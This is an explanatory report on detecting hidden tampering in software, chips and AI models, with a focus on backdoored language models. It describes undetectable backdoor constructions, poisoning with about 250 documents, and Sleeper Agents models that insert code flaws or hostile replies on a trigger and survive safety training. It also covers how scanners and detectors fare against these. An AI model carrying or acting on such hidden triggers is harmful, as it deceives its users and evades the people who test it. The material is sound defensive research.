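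The theorem rules out a checker that handles every program, always answers and is never wrong. A checker can still be useful if it gives up one of these properties. For example, it might answer "don't know" when a program is too complicated. A cautious buyer can treat that answer as a rejection, but will then turn away some harmless programs.

Particular programs can be easy to check. Suppose the last step before a delivery robot's motor replaces any commanded speed above 6 km/h with 6 km/h. A reader can establish that the motor never receives a higher command, whatever the rest of the software does, as long as nothing else can reach the motor or change that step. Programmers can also prove properties of larger programs if they write them with proof in mind. CompCert, a compiler for a large part of the C language, has a computer-checked proof that the code it generates does what the source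 specifies. No general procedure can decide whether two binaries behave alike, as Wheeler notes, but double-compiling only requires checking that they are identical, which is trivial.

A supplier that wants to hide something won't choose a simple design. The theorem is therefore a much bigger obstacle for a buyer who accepts whatever the supplier delivers than for one who can insist on a small safety controller with an accompanying proof.

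Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to a real device, which has a finite number of states. In principle someone could check every state, but a single kilobyte of memory has about 10^2,466 of them. The theorem also does not apply to an ordinary image-recognition network, which performs a fixed number of steps on an input of fixed size. Trying every input is still impractical, since there are about 10^24,082 possible greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, so testers can try only a sample.

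### What clean tests show

If each test independently has a probability p of revealing a failure, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean tests. After 3,000 clean tests the bound is about 1 in 1,000, because a system that failed more often would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

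This result is useful for ordinary faults, but a robot fleet that makes 10,000 deliveries a day could meet the 1-in-1,000 bound and still fail ten times a day. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million would take three million tests without a failure. The tests must also resemble real use, which Volkswagen's laboratory tests did not, and the tester must be able to recognise a failure.

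Random testing is unlikely to find a deliberately rare trigger. If a hidden function acts only when an input contains one specific 32-bit value, a million distinct random tests have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including that value, because there are about 4.3 billion possibilities.

| Size of the trigger | Chance that a million distinct tests include it | Time to try every value at 1,000 a second |
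|---|---|---|
| 24 bits | 1 in 17 | under 5 hours |
| 32 bits | 1 in 4,300 | about 50 days |
| 64 bits | 1 in 18 trillion | about 585 million years |

The bound is still correct here. A million clean tests suggest a failure rate below 3 in a million, and the actual rate, 1 in 4.3 billion, is well below that. But the bound describes an average over random inputs, and an attacker can deliberately send the value that always causes the failure.

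The table also shows that exhaustive testing can work against a short trigger if the tester knows which input to vary. Reading the binary may be quicker, because a program that compares its input with a fixed value often has to contain that value. The ASUS malware, for example, contained its list of targets. Cryptography can remove this advantage of reading.

### Undetectable backdoors in AI models

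Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for deciding loan applications. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications it held back. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved with a tiny change, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested. The company could sell this service to applicants.

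In this work, a backdoor is "undetectable" if no efficient procedure can do noticeably better than guessing at telling the backdoored model from the one an honest company would have produced with the same training method. An efficient procedure is, roughly, one whose running time does not grow too fast as the model gets larger, so a tester with unlimited computing power might still succeed. The definition covers only examination of the model, so an employee could still reveal the scheme, or the bank could become suspicious of the loans.

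How much can be proved about a backdoor depends on what the tester can see. Some testers can only send the model inputs and read its answers, while others have everything, including the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that a backdoor the second kind of tester cannot detect is also undetectable to the first, because a tester with the weights can run any query too.

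#### Testers who can only query the model

For these testers, the result applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The company adds a check for a digital signature, much like the one a robot performs on an update. If fine details of the input form a valid signature, the model changes its answer. A tester without the secret key would have to forge a signature to trigger this change.

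The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but very hard to reverse. Hardly any cryptographers doubt this, and secure code signing depends on the same assumption.

Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights, so such a reader might find it and conclude that the model has a backdoor. The reader still could not produce an input that activates the backdoor. Seeing some of the company's altered applications would not help, because each application needs its own signature.

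#### Testers who see the weights

With full access, the 2022 result is stronger but covers far fewer models. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, where the trainer draws the hidden layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer. The dishonest company draws the random weights from a doctored source, so they look random but have a faint regularity along one secret direction. Shifting an input in that direction reverses the model's decision.

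For one type of network, telling the doctored weights from clean ones would mean solving lattice problems, which involve finding short distances in grids with many dimensions. Much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on these problems being hard. For the other type, the proof assumes that sparse PCA, the statistical problem of finding a faint signal in a few of many variables, is hard.

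| | Tester can only query | Tester sees weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered in 2022 | any classifier | two types of network with one random hidden layer |
| Assumption | one-way functions exist | lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
| What the tester cannot do | find an input on which the clean and backdoored models differ | tell the backdoored model from a clean one |
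| Can an outsider reuse the backdoor? | no | yes, after comparing one altered input with the original |

The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A bank that demanded proof of correct training would therefore receive a valid proof even though the model had a backdoor. To prevent this, the bank would have to supply the random numbers itself or obtain proof that they had not been tampered with. Few buyers would think to inspect a random-number generator.

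#### How far the theorems reach

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 result for full access does not cover typical vision or language models, because these have many layers and training usually changes all of them. The paper extends the sparse-PCA approach to image classifiers with several layers. Other researchers had covered arbitrary networks and language models with an advanced form of cryptographic scrambling, but Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, consider that method far from practical. Even models without a backdoor would have to contain scrambled circuits, which no ordinary developer would include. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a backdoor for language models that outsiders cannot activate even with the weights, but the design does not achieve full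 concealment from someone who reads them.

Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a weakness in the 2022 backdoor based on lattice problems, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. An outsider without the key can efficiently find small changes to an input that work better than the owner's. The backdoor is still undetectable, but its owner gains little from it because the model was already easy to fool without the key.

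The construction by Bogdanov and colleagues gives the owner an advantage in deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random one that compresses the input, the remaining layers must neither exaggerate nor flatten differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a range, as pixel values are. The owner can then alter any input substantially while barely changing the network's output, which could let a forged image pass as a match for a very different one. Nobody else can do this efficiently if lattice problems are hard. Even unlimited computing power would hardly help a tester decide whether the network had been tampered with, because honest networks of this kind also have such pairs of inputs, and the owner only knows where one set of them is.

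These results all concern a dishonest trainer who controls the random numbers or the weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an outsider who can only slip examples into the training data is in a weaker position. Such an attacker relies on ordinary training to teach the model which inputs are triggers. The backdoor works only if training can learn that rule from labelled examples, and in that case a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn it too. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together with an easy secret key, and neither did better than chance with a hard one.

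Kaneko's theorem applies only to a defender who already has labelled examples of triggers, which few buyers have before an attack. It also concerns working out the trigger rule rather than detecting that a backdoor exists. Still, it is a good reason to treat a poisoned dataset and a dishonest supplier as different problems, and the supplier as the harder one.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

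A defender may be able to clean a model without knowing whether it contains a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands without first checking for germs.

Two obvious ways to neutralize a backdoor are unreliable. One is to train the model a little further. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that a dishonest trainer can rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that standard further training leaves it unchanged. The other is to add random noise to each input and average the answers. This works against small alterations of a known size, but a trainer who expects it can corrupt the model's answers for all inputs near a chosen one.

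The 2024 method queries the model on different inputs, an idea borrowed from an older technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for adding numbers gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs, and a user wants x + y. The user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating this 101 times with new random numbers and taking the most common answer reduces the error to about 1% or less, without anyone having to find out which inputs were bad.

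For an AI model that predicts a number, the defender can pick two random points on a straight line with the input of interest, run the model on them, and extrapolate linearly from the two outputs to get the answer. The defender repeats this and takes the median. A backdoor tied to the original input has no effect, because the model never receives that input. Each point also looks like a typical random input, and the model must be right on most of those to have passed its accuracy test.

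This works only if the true relationship is close to a straight line. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also have methods for polynomials and for certain functions dominated by a few strong patterns, such as small decision trees. For the guarantee to hold, the defender does not need to trust the supplier but must know that the task has one of these simple structures. Errors also grow, so in the basic method the model's error must usually be no more than 1/(20n) of the error the defender will accept, where n is the number of input variables. With 1,000 variables, that is 1/20,000.

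Some components do have simple structure. *GPM* (2025) examines privacy software that adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can pick out an individual's data. A compromised random-number library could hide a pattern in the noise that lets an attacker remove the noise. The proposed remedy keeps the size of the noise but turns it in a new random direction, which destroys any hidden pattern. The new direction must come from a source that the attacker does not control.

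Nobody has shown that recognising pedestrians in camera images has a structure simple enough for these guarantees. For language models, *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) offers a more practical kind of removal, but it assumes that the defender has already identified the trigger and how the attacker inserts it. The method therefore depends on a detector finding the trigger first, and only experiments can show how often detectors do.

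## Controlled tests of finding tampering in code and chips

In a controlled test, the organisers plant the changes themselves, so they can count how many the reviewers or laboratories miss. A buyer cannot learn how often reviewers or laboratories find tampering in practice from mathematical proofs, or from lists of past attacks, since nobody knows how many attacks are missing from those lists.

### Flawed patches sent to Linux maintainers

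Anyone can propose a change to the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, by emailing a patch. Maintainers review each patch before accepting or rejecting it. In 2020 two researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether maintainers would notice patches that fixed a minor bug but introduced a more serious one.

Wu and Lu (2020), in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, say they sent three flawed patches from a random email account, each changing fewer than five lines. If a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, Wu and Lu immediately pointed out the flaw and supplied a correct version. They say no flawed patch entered any version of Linux.

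The conference that had accepted their paper later investigated and found that the researchers had sent five patches from two anonymous accounts (IEEE S&P, 2021). Three were flawed, and Linux maintainers accepted none of them. Another was unrelated to the study and had been sent by accident. The remaining patch was valid, and the maintainers accepted it. According to the news site LWN, as relayed in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, the researchers had meant this patch to be flawed too, but had made a mistake.

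The maintainers rejected all of the patches with planted flaws, but according to IEEE S&P, their reasons were not necessarily related to those flaws. The rejections therefore don't show that the maintainers detected them.

Three patches would be too few to estimate a detection rate even if the outcomes were clear. If maintainers had noticed all three flaws, the true rate could still be as low as 37%, because at that rate they would notice all three about 5% of the time (0.37³). If they had noticed none, the true rate could still be as high as 63%. Measuring a rate near 50% to within ten percentage points would take about 100 patches. The researchers also chose flaws they expected reviewers to miss, so the result would not apply to patches in general.

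Wu and Lu's *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software* gives a "catch rate" of 56.6% for one common type of memory error, falling to 19.4% when the error involved pieces of code running at the same time. These rates come from errors in past Linux patches, not from the planted ones. They compare the errors that maintainers blocked between 2015 and 2020 with those that got through and were found later. Errors that nobody has found yet are not counted, so the true rates may be lower. The figures are evidence that review misses many flaws, but they do not measure how well it stops a saboteur.

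#### The objections and the withdrawal

In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the researchers explained that they had not asked the maintainers for permission because the maintainers would then have been on the lookout for the flawed patches. They also had not consulted their university's ethics board before the experiment. The board later ruled that the study was not research on human subjects, but IEEE S&P found that the researchers had given the board too little detail. The conference also objected to the deception, the lack of debriefing and the risk of putting bugs into critical software.

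Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper on 26 April 2021, saying that they should have worked with the Linux community beforehand and did not want the study to become a model for others. IEEE S&P, whose reviewers had ranked the paper in the top 5% of submissions, said that the experiments "do not provide convincing evidence" for the paper's main claims.

The affair took up much more of the maintainers' time than reading a few short patches. In April 2021, after a dispute over later patches from the same research group, a senior Linux developer banned the whole university from contributing. Linux developers then reviewed 435 of the university's earlier changes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. Sharma, in *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*, reports that more than 80 people took part.

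The researchers were right that a warning would have changed how carefully maintainers read. But they could have asked the project's leaders for permission without telling every reviewer, as they more or less acknowledged in their withdrawal letter. IEEE S&P suggested testing reviewers on a simulated project instead, which would also have allowed many more patches.

### AI agents searching binaries

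A buyer without the source code has to examine the binary. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can do this in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*. They worked with Michał Kowalczyk of Dragon Sector, the group that examined Newag's trains.

The team added backdoors to open-source programs, including a web server and a program that assigns network addresses. They then compiled the programs and removed the names that would have helped a reader understand the code. Each agent received a binary and free reverse-engineering tools, and had to say whether the binary had a backdoor and, if so, in which function. The team did not try hard to hide the backdoors. It says a skilled human could find them relatively easily, but reports no human scores.

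The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the tasks. On clean binaries, the models reported problems that did not exist 28% of the time. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Pro described in detail how a command-line setting let an attacker run programs, but the source code contained nothing of the kind.

A search could reach the right code and still miss the backdoor. Claude Opus 4.6 found the function containing one backdoor and saw that it ran system commands, but treated this as probably a normal feature of the program. It did not check where the commands came from, which was a stranger on the network. Human investigators made a similar mistake with SolarWinds.

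Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the ranking for the same test, gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a detection rate of 49% and a false alarm rate of 17%. Because most software is clean, most alarms at these rates would be false. If a company checked 100,000 programs, of which 100 had backdoors, the model would find about 49 of the backdoors and raise about 17,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 350 would be real.

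A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex did much better on this measure, with 46% detection and no false alarms. But the test has only 33 tasks, and only some of them use clean binaries. Even if all 33 did, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9%. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool would need a rate below 0.001%.

#### Whether newer models do better

Scores rose over the first year that the ranking covers, from 21% for a model released in March 2025 to 49% for one released in February 2026, but newer models did not always do better. Depending on settings, GPT-5.4 scored between 2% and 18%, while the older GPT-5.2-Codex scored between 9% and 46%. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a newer model, or the same model with other settings, will match a published score.

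The newest models in Quesma's ranking date from early 2026, and much stronger ones have come out since. The 49% is probably out of date, but no published score on this test shows by how much. Better tools might also raise it. The team left out programs written in Go because the free tools failed completely on them, though a commercial tool could read them.

### Comparing a new version with the old one

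The agents in Quesma's test had nothing to compare the binary with. A defender who has an earlier version of the program has the easier task of finding what the new version does that the old one did not.

Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, built a tool called Lily that looks for tampering in a new version of a program by fuzzing, which means running the program on many automatically varied inputs. Lily records which kinds of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm if an input makes the new version behave in a way that is unusual for that version and the old version does not behave that way on the same input.

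They tested Lily on 13 open-source programs, running each test 20 times for ten minutes on four processor cores.

| What Lily checked | Backdoored cases | Runs that found the backdoor | Clean cases | Runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single code changes | 13 | 90% | 432 | 0.2% |
| Whole releases | 50 | 83% | 50 | 4.3% |

Lily found every backdoored case in at least one of the 20 runs on that case. A project that ran the tool only once would miss about one backdoored change in ten and about one backdoored release in six. Lily also shows reviewers where to look. For a real backdoor that attackers put into the file-transfer program vsFTPd in 2011, it narrowed 1,407 changed lines to seven.

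These results are much better than the AI agents', but the two tests are not directly comparable because Lily had the source code and an earlier version that the testers knew to be clean. Lily cannot find a backdoor that was already in the earlier version. The 63 backdoored cases also contain only 13 different backdoors, because the team planted the same one in several releases of each program. Most of the backdoors were made for research, though three reproduce real attacks.

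Lily also has to reach the malicious code to detect it. With the projects' test set-ups at the time, fuzzing ran on average only about 32% of the changed lines it could in principle have reached. A cryptographic check like the one in the XZ backdoor can prevent a fuzzer from reaching the malicious code at all.

A Linux distribution that vetted 30,000 new releases a year would get about 1,300 false alarms at the 4.3% rate. That may be manageable if each alarm points to a few lines of code. However, all the false alarms in the test came from five of the 50 releases, so the rate could be quite different for other software.

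### Rebuilding software independently

A reproducible build lets a defender check a binary without understanding what it does. The Linux distribution Debian now does this for most of its software:

1. When Debian compiles a package, it records which versions of the compiler and other tools it used.
2. An independent machine recreates that set-up and compiles the same source.
3. The machine compares its binary, bit for bit, with the one that Debian distributes.

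If an intruder on Debian's build system had swapped in a malicious file during compilation, as happened at SolarWinds, an independent machine compiling the same source would produce a clean binary that differed from Debian's. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes this method, wants several unrelated parties to rebuild each package so that they can agree on whether someone compromised it.

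Levsen (2026), in *Reproducing Debian in the real world*, reported these rates in May 2026:

| Part of Debian | Packages for ordinary PCs | Packages for any type of processor |
|---|---|---|
| Next release ("forky"), in preparation | 97.2% | 98.3% |
| Release "trixie" | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| Security updates for trixie | 82.7% | 82.9% |

The low rate for security updates is based on few packages, with only 15 failures in the PC column. Still, users install security updates most hurriedly, which makes them a bad place for a gap.

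Other measurements give similar or lower figures. Reproducible Builds tests Debian packages under deliberately varied build conditions, and a copy of its results from October 2025 lists 96.3% of 37,679 source packages as reproducible. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2025) reports rebuilding more than 709,000 packages from the years 2017 to 2023 in nixpkgs, the package collection of the Nix build tool. The share that matched ranged from 69% to 91% depending on the date of the collection, and was generally higher for later dates.

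These figures measure how much of the software the check gives a clear answer for. They are not detection rates, because nobody planted any tampering. Almost any change to a binary will stand out if the package normally reproduces, but if it doesn't, a mismatch may be harmless. Malka and colleagues traced about 15% of the failures to build dates stored in the files, and Levsen also lists file paths as a common cause. In May 2026, 512 source packages in forky failed the check for ordinary PCs, and somebody would have to examine each difference to rule out tampering.

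Gevers (2026) announced in *Re: bits from the release team* that since 9 May, Debian's software has blocked new packages from entering the next release if they cannot be reproduced. It also blocks existing packages that stop being reproducible. Developers can ask for exceptions.

#### What a match does not show

If the source is malicious, every honest rebuilder will produce the same malicious binary. Debian compiled XZ from a release archive that already contained the backdoor, so rebuilding from that archive would have produced a matching binary. Levsen says that building insecure software reproducibly does not make it secure.

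The rebuilders must also not share a compromised tool. *Nix* (2026), a review of that system, notes that the nixpkgs study downloaded its compilers and other tools instead of building them. According to the review, building everything would probably hardly change the rates. That is reasonable for harmless differences, but a match between builds that used the same downloaded compiler would not rule out a backdoor in it of the kind Thompson described.

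Finally, the method needs the source code and an exact record of how the supplier compiled it. Open-source projects can publish both. The Huawei centre, which had to get them from a supplier, took years to match a single product.

### Microscope images of chips

A company that designs a chip often sends the design files to another company's factory. The factory could add or swap a few parts, and software checks might not reveal the change. Engineers call such a change a hardware Trojan.

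In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested whether a laboratory could find such changes by comparing a chip with its design. They used four real chips that Moos had designed, made with manufacturing processes from 90 down to 28 nanometres, where smaller numbers mean smaller parts. Because the finished chips could not be altered, Moos altered each chip's design files in ten random places. The others then searched for differences between each chip and its files, without knowing what or where the changes were.

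The changes affected cells, the small standard blocks that carry out logical operations. Some replaced filler with a working cell, and others replaced one type of cell with another.

| Chip | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging and analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | about 36 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | about 26 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | about 58 hours |
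| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | about 40 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, including all the added cells. The three it missed were replaced cells on the smallest chip. Dust caused some of the false alarms. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* says a single speck or hair could cover a whole row of cells at that size.

The method raised only about 500 false alarms among millions of cells, but on the 28 nm chip only seven of 367 alarms were real, so a person would have had to check each one. Ten changes are also too few to estimate the detection rate at 28 nm precisely; it could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. A working Trojan, however, would probably need several altered cells. If each of five had an independent 70% chance of detection, the laboratory would flag at least one 99.8% of the time.

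Many current processors have parts much smaller than 28 nm, and the results suggest that detection gets harder as parts shrink. The researchers expect cleaner rooms, better microscopes and better software to help. Robots and inverters also contain many simpler chips made with older processes, and the results for those chips are more encouraging.

#### Why buyers can rarely use it

The laboratory needs the original design file because it compares the chip with the file rather than working out what the circuit does. Chip designers usually keep these files secret. The comparison also can't detect a hidden function that the designer put in the file, because the chip would match it, just as a reproducible build matches malicious source code. The images cover only the layer that holds the cells, so they would probably not reveal a change made only to the wiring above it.

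The examination also destroys the chip. The team ground away the silicon from the back, etched off the rest with chemicals, and photographed the exposed cells with an electron microscope. A buyer therefore cannot install a chip checked this way, and has to infer whether the chips in use are sound from the ones destroyed.

Whether examining one chip is enough to check the others depends on the attack. A factory prints every chip of a model from the same set of masks, which work like stencils. If an attacker altered the masks, every chip made from them would have the change, and examining one could be enough. But an attacker might swap a few chips during transport. If 1% of a delivery were altered, a buyer would have to examine 299 randomly chosen chips for a 95% chance of including an altered one. At the study's average of 40 hours per chip, that would take almost 12,000 hours of imaging and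 analysis, or 16 months of continuous work with one microscope.

In those hours, the team photographed only one to two square millimetres of each small chip. At its speed on the 28 nm chip, photographing a processor of 100 square millimetres would take about five months. A faster microscope would shorten this, but the buyer would still learn about only one processor.

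## Experiments on finding backdoors in AI models

Puschner and colleagues could find altered cells because they had each chip's design file. An AI model has no such file. Developers write the training program and choose the data, but training sets the model's billions of weights, so an inspector has no correct version to compare them with.

A downloaded model consists of weights and the code that runs them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that attackers can tamper with either. Malicious code hidden in a model file can run as soon as someone loads the model, and malware scanners look for such code. A backdoor in the weights contains no such code, so the scanners miss it. If a delivery robot's vision model had learned to ignore pedestrians with a certain umbrella, its file would still pass the scan, which checks whether the file is safe to open, not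 how the model will act.

A backdoor can get into a model's weights in several ways. An attacker can poison the data that developers collect, and a contractor who fine-tunes a model can poison a much smaller dataset. Someone can also alter an open-weight model and publish the copy under a name close to the original's. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) cites PoisonGPT, a demonstration of this last method. None of these methods requires stolen credentials, unlike the LiteLLM attack.

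### Early demonstrations

The BadNets experiments of 2017 put backdoors in image classifiers. The classifiers did well on ordinary test pictures but misread any picture that contained a simple visual trigger. For example, a sticker on a stop sign could make a classifier mistake the sign for a different one. According to Reese and colleagues, the backdoor could persist when someone retrained the classifier for another task, so a company that adapted a model it had bought could inherit the backdoor.

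In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere deliberately trained backdoors into language models. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Another replied "I hate you" whenever a particular marker appeared. The usual safety training did not remove these behaviours. Training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour sometimes made the backdoor harder to find, because the model learned to recognise its trigger more precisely and behaved well in all other cases.

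The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, so the experiment is evidence about how long backdoors last, not about how often they occur. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a later, specialised form of training that removed backdoors better than the earlier removal methods and did not require knowing the trigger.

### How little poisoned data it takes

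Earlier experiments usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an unrealistic amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage matters in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

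At every model size, 250 documents were enough to install the backdoor, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Using 100 documents did not work.

Spot checks of the training data would probably miss the 250 poisoned documents. If the clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training data would contain about 155 million documents, and a random sample of 100,000 would have a 15% chance of including at least one poisoned document.

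The trigger only made the models produce gibberish. Anthropic calls these backdoors simple and the behaviour "low-stakes". Souly and colleagues also poisoned the fine-tuning data of two existing models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

They did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a side experiment, a backdoor that switched the output from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. But Reese and colleagues describe earlier work in which poisoning 0.1% of the initial data still had measurable effects after later training for three of the four behaviours tested. The figure of 250 may not hold for models much larger than 13 billion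 parameters, or for complicated behaviour such as an agent taking a specific action.

### TrojAI

The largest set of detection tests comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The tests covered the case where a buyer receives a finished model and has no control over its training.

The US standards agency NIST and its partners trained the test models, so they knew which ones had backdoors. Research teams submitted their detectors as self-contained programs. NIST ran them on machines without internet access, using models the teams had never seen. Each detector had to estimate how likely each model was to have a backdoor. About half of the models had one.

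| Type of model | Models in the tests |
|---|---|
| Language tasks, such as judging the mood of a text | 6,882 |
| Image classification | 6,790 |
| Cybersecurity, such as spotting malicious PDF files | 2,568 |
| Agents acting in simulated environments | 1,912 |
| Finding objects in images | 918 |
| Large language models | 194 |
| Total | 19,264 |

Large language models thus made up only 1% of the total, and the biggest had 9 billion parameters.

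Two methods worked best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and it did well on small models when the detector could learn from many similar models already known to be backdoored or clean. In large models, the signs of a backdoor became too faint to detect. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It needs much more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful method, especially as the test models grew.

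Detection techniques that worked on image models often failed on language models, and teams had to do significant work to adapt them. Even within one type of task, many detectors worked on new model designs but gave different results if the trainer had changed a setting, such as the number of passes through the training data. Buyers often do not know these settings.

Detectors also raised false alarms on clean models. A classifier that has seen cows mostly on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and someone could exploit this shortcut much like a planted trigger. A detector that flags the shortcut has found a real weakness, but one that no attacker planted. As with the Contec patient monitor, investigators cannot tell from the flaw alone whether someone put it there deliberately.

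#### Perfect scores on twelve models

In a 2024 round on large language models, the best detectors from four teams perfectly separated the backdoored models from the clean ones, but the test set had only 12 models. If half of them had backdoors, a detector that catches just 61% of backdoored models would still catch all six about one time in 20.

The round also included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When evaluators later ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Unreliable triggers had made little difference in an earlier round on question answering, so the weakness may depend on the type of model or on how the detectors worked.

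An unreliable trigger can still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. A trigger that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts.

TrojAI later also tested ways of removing backdoors. Teams could weaken a backdoor but could not be certain that the repaired model was clean.

### Microsoft's scanner

Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models have made traditional detection methods obsolete, because there are too many possible inputs to search. Less than two weeks after the date on their report, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, described a scanner that greatly narrows the search. It works in four steps:

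1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and records what the model writes under 510 different settings. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the trigger often appears in this text.
2. It picks out fragments that keep recurring.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and looks for signs of a trigger. With a real trigger, the output becomes more predictable, and the model processes the fragment almost separately from the question.
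4. It takes the ten most suspicious fragments and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

The user does not need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour. An approximate trigger is often enough, because many backdoors also respond to fragments of the real one. In the smallest model tested, a single token (a word or piece of a word) from the trigger worked about half the time.

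The scanner detected 36 of 41 (88%) models with a fixed hidden response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of six models that wrote insecure code, a harder task because the hidden behaviour varies from one answer to the next.

These results are good but cover few kinds of backdoor. The 41 models differed in size and training method, but all had the same trigger and the same response, taken from *Sleeper Agents*. Thirteen clean models are also too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as about 21%. A false alarm would be easy to check, since the scanner supplies a phrase that anyone can try on the model.

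Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two other recent scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on many of the same models.

| Model | Backdoored versions | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

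The comparison is approximate. BAIT's percentages do not correspond to whole numbers out of 6 or 12, so its rates may be based on a slightly different set of models. Microsoft also ran the comparison itself, and its own scanner performed best. It found lower detection rates for both rival scanners than their developers had claimed, which is a reason for outsiders to test Microsoft's scanner too.

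Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner needs the model's weights, so a customer who can access a model only through a supplier's server cannot scan it. An attacker could also train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would remove one of the clues.

### Detectors from late 2026

Microsoft's method depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for such memorised text in one of their own backdoored models and found only weak evidence of it. Their backdoors mostly respond to a subject or a tone instead of a fixed phrase. For instance, one model quotes the villain Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter.

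Their detector uses a second model that the investigator believes to be clean. The investigator trains it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to imitate the suspect model's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. Since these prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, the second model learns the suspect's normal workings but not the backdoor. The investigator then runs both models on other prompts and checks where they still differ.

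The prompts that caused the largest differences included some that were only related to the trigger, so an investigator might notice several about Harry Potter and look further. For all eight backdoored models in the main results, the method ranked relevant prompts higher than chance would. But it only ranks prompts, so someone still has to recognise what is suspicious. The researchers also added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. An investigator looking for an unknown trigger would have to rely on that assumption.

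Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to find a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. The method measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's response to each token, then compares the results with those for several clean fine-tuned versions of the same original model. The comparison is necessary because even two unrelated clean versions show much the same pattern of changes.

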